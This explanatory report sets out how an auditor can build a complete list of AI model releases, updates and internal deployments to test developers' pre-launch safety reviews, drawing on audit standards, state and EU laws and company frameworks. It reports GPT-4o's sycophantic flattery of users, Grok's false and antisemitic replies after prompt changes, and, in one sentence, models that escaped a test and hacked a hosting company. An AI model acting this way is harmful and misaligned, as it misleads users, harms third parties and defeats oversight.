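# Establishing a complete population of AI model releases and internal deployments for audit testing

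## What an auditor needs to know before choosing launches to test

An audit of an AI developer's safety procedures is an independent check on whether the developer follows them. Several companies that build large AI models have published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, under which they assess a model for dangerous capabilities before putting it into use. An auditor checking whether a company kept to its policy over a year selects from a list of that year's launches and looks for evidence that the company reviewed each model beforehand. A trustworthy list is harder to get than it sounds. If it omits the launches that nobody reviewed, the auditor can do everything else correctly and still wrongly conclude that the company followed its policy.

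Financial auditors have faced the same difficulty for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their standards cover company accounts, so they apply to AI models only by analogy, but the analogy is close. In both cases an outsider wants to know whether a required step happened every time it should have, and the organisation under audit holds most of the evidence.

### The safety review as a control

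A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a safety review before deployment. For this control, a developer's policy might require the safety team to write a report on the capabilities and safeguards of any new or altered model, and a named executive to sign it, before the model goes into use. That rule is the requirement, and the signed and dated report is the evidence, provided it identifies the model it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two real policies that call for such reports. OpenAI compiles test results into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, along with a Safeguards Report on planned protections. Anthropic sends similar reports to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy.

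A deviation is a launch for which the developer did not perform the control as required. The definition is deliberately narrow. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives the example of a rule that staff must stamp every paid invoice "Paid". A paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation, but a vaguer complaint that staff failed to cancel the supporting documents effectively is not, because the rule doesn't require that. Similarly, a launch on Tuesday is a deviation if the safety review report was signed on Thursday. If the report was signed on Monday but is shallow, the launch is a deviation only if the rule sets a standard of depth. An auditor who thinks the shallow report is worthless should say so, but as a criticism of the rule rather than as a deviation.

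Missing paperwork counts against the developer. *AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It says that an auditor who can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable substitute to a selected item should ordinarily treat the item as a deviation. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the equivalent standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires this without the qualifier "ordinarily". A developer that reviewed a model and then lost the report would therefore have a deviation. Under a softer rule, a developer that had skipped a review could avoid a deviation by claiming to have lost the report. A deviation does not prove harm, however. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no sign of approval may still have been proper. Similarly, a model that skipped its review may be safe.

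### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because it doesn't operate as designed. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes with the federal inspectors general for audits of federal bodies, has the auditor first check whether a control is suitably designed and whether the organisation has put it in place, then test whether it operates effectively.

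Suppose the developer's rule called for a safety review only when a product received a new name. Staff could follow the rule all year, and a test of operation would find no deviations, even though every update under an old name went out unreviewed. The more familiar failure is the opposite one, in which people skip an excellent rule when a deadline is close. The AICPA advises auditors not to rely on a control that staff do not apply as prescribed, however well it is designed.

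To understand how a launch process is designed, an auditor can read the policy and follow one or two launches through the process. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter of a later AICPA guide, does not class this as sampling, because the auditor draws no conclusion about the items left unexamined. But a conclusion about how the process operated over a whole year also covers launches the auditor did not examine, so the auditor has to know what those launches were.

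The auditor also has to be able to check the control afterwards. If the safety review is an unrecorded conversation, the auditor has nothing to inspect. The AICPA guide gives the example of bridge toll collection, where the auditor must choose days and places in advance and go to watch. An auditor who arrives after the year has ended cannot do that for the year's model launches.

### Why the list comes before the sample

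The FRC defines a population as the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. For the safety review, the population is every launch event in the audit period to which the review should have applied, whether or not it did. A launch event is any change that puts a new or altered model into use: a release, an update to a live model, a fine-tuned variant or an internal deployment. (Laws and company policies draw this boundary in different places, which the next section takes up.)

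Launches that skipped the safety review usually left no report, so an auditor who samples from the safety team's folder of review reports will miss them. Suppose a company made ten launches and reviewed eight, so the true deviation rate is 20%. The folder holds eight reports, and the auditor will find no skipped reviews whether they read three reports or all eight.

Accountants face the same problem when they test whether a company bills for everything it ships. The AICPA warns that a sample of bills can never reveal goods shipped without one, so the right population is usually the shipments. The PCAOB states the general principle in *AS 2315*, which says that the auditor should determine that the population suits the specific audit objective, and to find omitted items must select from a source that includes them. That passage is in the part of the standard on testing account balances. For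 tests of controls, the PCAOB asks the auditor to consider how the sample relates to the objective of the test, and adds that every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, which an unlisted launch does not have.

The same standard separates two ways of being wrong. Sampling risk is the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion from the one that testing every item would have given. Larger samples reduce it. Nonsampling risk covers every other source of error, including the choice of a procedure that cannot answer the question. The PCAOB's illustration is an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books: however many reply, the exercise cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. Drawing launches from the review folder is an error of the second kind, and a larger sample does nothing for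 it. It may even make matters worse, because a clean result on a big sample looks more convincing. (An amended version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026, the date to which the PCAOB (2025) postponed its new quality control standard and related changes.)

The list an auditor tests is complete if it includes everything that belongs to the population. The AICPA guide gives the example of an auditor who wants to test all of a year's payment vouchers and selects them from a filing cabinet. The auditor learns only about the vouchers in the cabinet, not about any that someone has removed. GAO accepts file drawers as a source for a sample only where the auditor has determined that they contain the whole population. The FRC likewise expects the auditor to obtain evidence of completeness. An auditor can start with the developer's assurance that the list is complete,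 but that assurance comes from the party under audit.

### Which way to trace

Auditors test for missing items by picking items from a separate source and checking whether the records include them. In GAO's examples, an auditor checks that recorded expenses are real by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the invoices behind them. To check that recorded revenue is complete, the auditor instead picks shipments from the shipping log and looks for them in the ledger, because a search that starts from the ledger can't find a sale that nobody recorded.

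For AI models, the counterpart of the ledger is the inventory, the developer's own list of launch events. An auditor can check whether the company reviewed the launches it listed by tracing them from the inventory to the review reports. To find launches missing from the inventory, the auditor starts with independent records and checks them against it. These records could include server logs of which model files were loaded and when, billing data, and the tickets engineers raise to change a live system. They are useful because people keep them for other purposes. A launch that someone forgot to list may still appear in them, and someone who left it out deliberately would have to tamper with several systems to hide it.

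Completeness testing should come first, because otherwise the auditor samples from a list whose gaps are still unknown. If the auditor finds omissions, the AICPA's remedy is to draw from a better list or test the omitted items separately. GAO's shipping log is one that the auditor believes to be reasonably complete, but that is a judgement, and the auditor will miss any launch recorded in neither the inventory nor the chosen log. Using more than one independent source reduces this risk. A later section covers the item-by-item matching, known as reconciliation.

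### What makes model launches hard to count

A model launch is harder to define than a shipment, which is a physical event with a date and a destination. Much of the difficulty arises because the name people use for a model does not always identify the system that answers them.

A snapshot is a fixed set of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Engineers can identify a snapshot by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes if any weight changes. An alias is the name users see for a product or an API (the interface through which other software calls the model). The developer can point an alias at different snapshots over time. In the invented case below, the alias "assistant-latest" pointed to three snapshots in one year.

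| Dates in service | Snapshot | What changed | Safety review on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January to 14 April | A | First version | Signed 6 January |
| 15 April to 2 September | B | Further training on user feedback | None |
| 3 September to 31 December | C | New weights, cheaper to run | None |

If the developer keeps its inventory by product name, this is one line with one valid review, and the auditor finds no deviations in one launch. If the inventory is kept by snapshot, the auditor finds two deviations in three launches. The results differ, without anyone falsifying anything, because the two inventories use different sampling units, the individual items that make up the population. The AICPA guide gives a similar example of a voucher that pays several invoices. If the rule requires approval of each invoice, the auditor may need to count invoice lines instead of vouchers. Similarly,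 counting aliases is too coarse when the rule requires a review of every new or altered model.

Counting snapshots can miss important changes and include trivial ones. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation. Rewriting it can change how a model treats all its users, but the weights and their hash stay the same, so an inventory built on hashes won't record the change. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower data, produces new weights with each run, so a developer that lets customers fine-tune models on its platform could have thousands of variants, most of them trivial. Somebody has to decide which prompt changes and fine-tuned variants the review rule covers, preferably before the auditor starts counting.

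Staged rollouts make the launch date ambiguous. A developer may send 1% of traffic to a new snapshot, then 10%, then all of it, so for a while two snapshots answer under the same alias. If the executive signs the review at the 10% stage, whether the launch complied depends on which stage counts as going into use. If the developer abandons a rollout at 5%, the model may never be entered in the inventory, even though people used it. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff or systems, is the hardest to see from outside because it needs no announcement or price list, and there may be no customers to notice a change.

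In the AICPA guide's example of an auditor choosing from invoices numbered 1 to 12,500, the numbering makes gaps visible. Model launches have no such series unless the developer creates one. The guide also covers controls that change partway through the year, in which case the auditor has to decide whether one sample is enough or two are needed. AI developers also revise their rules. Stelling and colleagues compare what two versions of Google DeepMind's framework say about the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In version 2.0, the company said it "will" update the safety case through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it said it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. The same missing update could be a deviation under the first wording and permissible under the second, so the inventory needs dates as well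 as names.

### Internal audit in developers' published frameworks

In many industries, an internal audit department separate from the people who run the controls would already have tested some of this. AI developers' public frameworks show little sign of such a department. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework has nothing on the criterion, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. On internal audit, seven companies scored 0%: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Microsoft scored 50%. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under corporate governance that includes independent internal audit, though the assessors could not tell whether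 that audit would examine AI risks and controls or only procedure.

The same frameworks score much higher on the decision to launch. Six of the companies scored 75% for defining who decides whether a model may proceed and on what basis. No company had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management, which is where an auditor might expect to find a master list of launches. Based on published evidence, several developers have designed a launch review, but few have committed to checking internally that it happens.

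The scores need some care in this context. Stelling and colleagues marked G42 down because its internal audits verify compliance with the policy and do not assess whether the controls work. They note a similar limit on Anthropic's commitment to outside reviews about once a year, which cover procedure only. For the question of whether every launch received its review, procedural compliance is exactly what an auditor wants to test, so those two commitments are worth more here than the criticism suggests. (SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework.)

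The assessment covers published commitments, which may not match practice. A company might run a capable internal audit team without mentioning it, or break a promise it has published. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary document on a model's testing and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results. Policies have also changed since the scoring. Anthropic's marks refer to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

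## What laws and company frameworks count as a release

A model that one law covers can fall outside another, and the company's own policy may be wider or narrower than either. An auditor therefore has to settle which rule the audit is testing before deciding which launches belong in the population. Whether a launch counts under a rule usually depends on how much computing power went into the model, how much the model has changed, and who can use it.

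### California's threshold and what counts towards it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and applies to "frontier models". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines these as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

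The count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies. A model can therefore exceed the threshold after its first release. If the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later training adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated version is a frontier model even though the original was not.

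A variant's compute total also includes the compute used to train the model it came from. If a developer fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuning adds 10^22, the variant is already over the threshold, even though the fine-tuning added only one part in 20,000. The threshold therefore determines which families of models the Act covers, but it does not exclude trivial variants within a covered family.

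Under a second test, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act's definitions do not include "substantially modified". Instead, a large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

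The developer therefore writes the criteria that determine the size of its own population. An auditor can check whether staff applied those criteria consistently, but a missing report isn't a deviation if the published criteria exclude the update. Smaller frontier developers must produce only a shorter transparency report and don't have to publish criteria, so an auditor would have to ask them what criteria they used.

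"Deploy" is also defined narrowly, as making the model available to a third party. This excludes use by the developer's own staff and access that a third party gets mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. Letting an outside laboratory test an unreleased model for bioweapons knowledge would therefore not trigger a report. Giving paying customers a model for ordinary work probably would, even if the developer calls it a "research preview".

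A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

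Those summaries describe assessments, so they may omit a model that staff used internally but nobody assessed. An auditor who built the population of internal deployments from them would repeat the mistake of sampling from the folder of finished reviews. The public can't use the summaries as a cross-check either, because the state receives them in confidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists the removal of these assessments from public disclosure among the late changes.

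### Capable models below the line

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it knows what the model can do. Compute has become a less reliable stand-in. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

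The figure appears to include the later stages of training, which SB 53 counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the total covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first run. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used considerably less than the threshold.

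On those figures, SB 53 required no transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026. An auditor who used the Act to define the population would omit most of that year's models from a leading developer. A compute threshold excludes the models that a company trained most efficiently, not the weak or obsolete ones, and as training methods improve, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

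*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's McCandlish similarly argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's proposal to Congress would require independent safety tests above that level. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

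McCandlish also blames the compute threshold for a gap that became public in 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threshold may not be the whole explanation, because three of the Act's four categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A serious break-in could fall outside those three even if the model was well over the threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that the company now wanted California to toughen it.

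Outsiders also often cannot tell which models a law with a compute threshold covers, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. After Anthropic's disclosure, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26 and that several of its Opus models were below. To avoid guessing, an auditor needs a running total of training compute for each family of models, with the records behind it. If a total is close to the threshold, whether the Act applies could depend on how a single item is counted, such as a training run that crashed and restarted.

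### New York, Illinois and the first required audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to the California and Illinois laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor can start by expecting a launch to count as a release in all three states or in none.

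Small differences in wording still matter for borderline launches. California's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and the Illinois bill adds "researching" to that list. Access for a university group that studies an unreleased model, but doesn't test it for the developer, fits the Illinois exclusion more easily than California's. The auditor should use New York's own text to decide whether a launch there counts as a release.

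The laws differ most on audits. California's legislators considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but dropped that and several other provisions in response to the bill's opponents. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the California and New York laws do not. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later.

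The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the method and information behind the findings.

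The audit must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", the usual American name for the rules of financial auditing. The bill does not specify how those rules apply to AI models. If auditors read the phrase literally, they will have a legal reason to ask for evidence that the list of launches is complete, and the right of access lets them obtain it.

Whether a population is complete depends on the definition that sets its scope. The Illinois bill uses California's definition of a frontier model, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the method of counting them. By Kaplan's figures, an audit using this definition would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026. The auditor could correctly report full compliance, and many readers would assume that someone had checked all of the company's models. The audit report could prevent this misunderstanding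 by stating how many launches fell outside the act and why each one did.

### The European approach to updates

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's rules for such models but not under SB 53. Developers can show that they comply with the EU rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting such a model on the European market.

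In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the large initial training run as part of the life of the same model. A year of updates can therefore count as one model, with one report that the developer has to keep current. In the "assistant-latest" example, snapshot B had further training on user feedback, so it would be the same model as snapshot A. Snapshot C had new weights, and its status would depend on whether they came from a new initial training run.

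A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25 operations. If the original is a model with systemic risk and its compute is unknown, the company instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary customer fine-tuning uses far less compute than either cutoff.

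The Commission's test determines who is responsible for a modified model. It is a poor guide to whether the modification is safe, because a short fine-tuning run could remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. An auditor who used the one-third rule to decide which of a developer's own variants need a safety review would exclude nearly all of them.

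When a developer updates its own model, it may also have to change the Model Report. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules. Under the framework, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs updating.

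OpenAI lists three circumstances in which it will consider an update unnecessary:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

The second of these deserves an auditor's attention because it depends on a plan. If the more capable model is three months late, the old report stays out of date for longer than the exception was meant to allow. An auditor would want to see the planned date as staff recorded it at the time, and what they did when it passed.

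### OpenAI's scope clause

The same framework defines the population of models subject to OpenAI's legal duties. Its processes apply to covered models used outside the company and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. Covered models are those that meet California's definition of a frontier model or the European definition of a model with systemic risk.

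An auditor can work with the first half. Whether a model was available outside the company is a fact that access records can establish. The second half gives no way to tell which internal deployments are the "cases". Two auditors could read the clause, examine the same internal coding model and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would be wrong. Until OpenAI supplies a criterion, the auditor can list the internal deployments and record which ones the company treated as covered, but has no firm basis for calling the others deviations. (Companies and outside evaluators also disagree about what an internal deployment is, which a later section covers.)

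OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, its own approach to severe risks, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could therefore be outside the Frontier Governance Framework and still need a review under the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI told an auditor that a launch was "out of scope", the auditor would have to ask which framework the company meant.

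OpenAI's framework, like Google DeepMind's version 3.0, uses the word "may": OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable moments, such as the release of an updated model. Because these evaluations are optional, the auditor can report how often OpenAI ran them, but not a deviation rate.

### When one assessment covers several models

A developer that makes dozens of small changes a year can't reasonably repeat a full assessment for each, so many launches rely on an earlier one. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk shows why developers need to state the limits of such coverage. The report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out later. The names don't make this clear, and because Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's smaller model lines, a reader might easily assume that an assessment of the larger Opus model also covered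 them.

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and published the report in October. A report published after launch can assess a model's risks well without showing that anyone reviewed the model before launch. To test a control that has to operate before a model is used, the auditor would look for an earlier document, such as a signed decision that the assessment of a previous model still applied.

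When a developer applies an existing assessment to another snapshot of a model, it should record which snapshot it assessed and which one it is applying the assessment to, and explain why the differences between them don't matter. Test results on both snapshots are better evidence than a statement that the update was minor. The explanation should also cover how people will use the model. An assessment of a chat product with usage filters may not hold for a variant with the same weights that can run code on a customer's servers.

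A series of small updates can also stretch an assessment's coverage too far. Suppose a developer fully assesses one version and then releases five updates, each scoring 4% higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. Every change looks minor if staff compare each update only with the one before, but the fifth update scores about 22% higher than the version that was fully assessed. OpenAI's rule avoids this in principle because it requires staff to consider what has changed since the last update to the Model Report. An auditor can check that staff used that baseline rather than the previous version.

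SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", but it isn't obvious who applies the modification when a customer supplies the fine-tuning data and starts the training on the developer's machines. A developer could reasonably assess its fine-tuning service once, with limits on what customers can do, and let that assessment cover the fine-tuned variants. The auditor would then list the service as a launch event and use the platform's logs to check that the variants stayed within the limits.

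### Five launches under each rule

The table below applies the rules to five launch events. It assumes that the developer is large and sells in Europe, that its flagship and internal models are both above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the fine-tuned variant is its own. The first column of rules follows the wording of the California and Illinois laws. New York has no separate column because its law is very similar.

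| Launch event | State laws | EU Code and Commission guidelines | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Transparency report by the time of release | Model Report before release in the EU | Covered: assessment and Model Report |
| Small update | Report only if the developer's criteria class it as a substantial modification | Same model; the existing report may need an update | Report update if the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker; lighter tests optional |
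| Fine-tuned variant | Over the threshold by inheritance; report only if substantially modified | Same model; the one-third test applies only to other companies | Report update if further training materially changes capabilities |
| System prompt change | No training compute added; the developer's criteria decide | Same model; the existing report may need an update | Report update if the new use materially increases risk |
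| Internal-only model | No transparency report; the framework must address internal use, with regular summaries of any risk assessments | No Model Report if the model never reaches the EU market | Covered "in some cases" |

Only the new flagship has a clear yes in every column. For the small update, the fine-tuned variant and the prompt change, the answer depends on whether someone judges the change to be substantial or material. If the flagship had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the state-law column would be empty for all the models built on it, but the European column would stay the same.

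An auditor should list every launch event before deciding which ones the rule excludes. Each exclusion is a judgement that someone may have got wrong or made under deadline pressure, and nobody can check it if the excluded launch was never listed. Google and xAI have both released models on the grounds that no new assessment was necessary, and outsiders could dispute those decisions only because they knew about the launches.

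For each excluded launch, the list should give the rule, the reason, the evidence, the name of the person who decided and the date of the decision. An auditor can check a reason like "Total training compute 7 × 10^25, from the attached training records, against a threshold of 10^26", but not "Below threshold" alone. The date shows whether the developer decided before the launch or found a reason only when the auditor asked. The auditor can then test some of the exclusions the same way as the reviews.

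A full list also remains usable if the rules change. Suppose a developer released three models in a year, with totals of 4 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. The population is one model under California's present threshold and would be three under the threshold that Anthropic recommends. If California adopted that threshold, a developer that had kept records only for the covered model would have to reconstruct the other two models' records from whatever its engineers had saved.

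## Changes to live products: the GPT-4o update and the Grok prompt changes of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each changed a live product without changing its name, and then had to undo the changes. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, altered the model's weights, and the company had reviewed it beforehand. xAI made three changes to the instructions its chatbot Grok received, and at least one of them bypassed review. Both companies published enough detail to show what an inventory must record for an auditor to find such changes.

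### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two post-mortems, published on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

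OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The sampling unit therefore has to be the combined update, because an auditor who treated each adjustment as a separate item could find a good test result for every one and learn little about the model that people used.

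OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined update, which used fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable test results and decided to launch the update.

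### How an auditor would classify the update

By OpenAI's account the update went through the required review, so an auditor who found the dated test results and the launch decision would record no deviation. The fault lay in the design of the review. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process had no test for it. If the auditor called this a deviation, the company might respond by enforcing more strictly a process that its staff had followed. (The auditor would still need the original records, because OpenAI wrote the post-mortem after the launch.)

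OpenAI then promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for volunteers. Once these rules are in force, a launch without that approval is a deviation, but the post-mortem gives no start dates. It is harder to audit how OpenAI responds to testers' doubts, because it committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals without defining how strong a signal has to be.

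OpenAI runs A/B tests after the safety checks but before the final decision to launch, which makes the launch date unclear, as a staged rollout does. If the rule requires approval before any use, approval after the A/B test is late.

OpenAI's public statements also do not give an auditor a count of the updates. The company said it had released five "major updates" to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but this figure covers only updates focused on personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI did not make clear whether it includes April's. Each of the five involved new training, so there had been at least six snapshots under one name, including the original model. Release notes would not have given a full count either. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that the notes contained too little information. It has since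 promised to announce even subtle updates, which an auditor could check by comparing the announcements with the deployment logs.

### Three changes to Grok

Grok answers questions on its own website and on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was in Grok 3's search instructions, according to *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025). xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users complained.

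Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because users could inspect the prompt. That is a fair defence of openness, but users found the line only after it had gone live, so their inspection did not replace a review before launch. The change was a deviation if xAI had a rule in February requiring approval, because the employee would have broken it. Otherwise, the control was missing.

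The second incident is easier to classify. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up an unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes, as Czopek (2025) documented in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*. By xAI's own account, reported in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the change bypassed an existing code review for prompt edits, which makes it a deviation.

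The problem lasted a few hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained access to the prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added old instructions to that input. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Others told it to match the tone of the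 post it was answering and to reply like a human, which led it to reinforce the hate speech already in a thread. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

The safeguards promised in May might not have helped here, because nobody needed to edit a prompt file. In its full statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI said it follows standard testing procedures before releasing changes to @grok. It described the tests for a new model version in detail but mentioned no test of the 7 July update. If staff skipped a required test, the update was a deviation. If they ran one and it missed the fault, the test was inadequate. If the procedures applied only to new model versions, the update was never in the population.

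xAI's later letter to members of Congress favours a broad population. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, insisted that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, Jewish Insider reported. An auditor who took her at her word would count the code update and ask for its evaluation. Another group of lawmakers had already asked what checks xAI had introduced after May, and whether the July update had followed a different process, in the letter published as the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

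### Why a list of weights would miss the Grok changes

Lim told Congress that the July incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. xAI and its staff had also attributed the February and May incidents to prompt edits. An inventory that recorded only weight changes would therefore have had no entry for any of the three.

Adding the published prompts to the inventory would not have captured the instructions blamed for the July incident. The programmer Simon Willison checked xAI's prompt history on GitHub and found that those instructions had never appeared there (Willison, 2025). He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing could still have missed the July change if the system copied the prompt file before the upstream code added its text.

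The cause of the July incident is disputed. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Willison at first suspected those lines. Wendling (2025) reported in *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* that Musk blamed a "system prompt regression", then said there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Whatever the cause, the weekend prompt edit and the code update both belong on an auditor's list because both changed what the model received.

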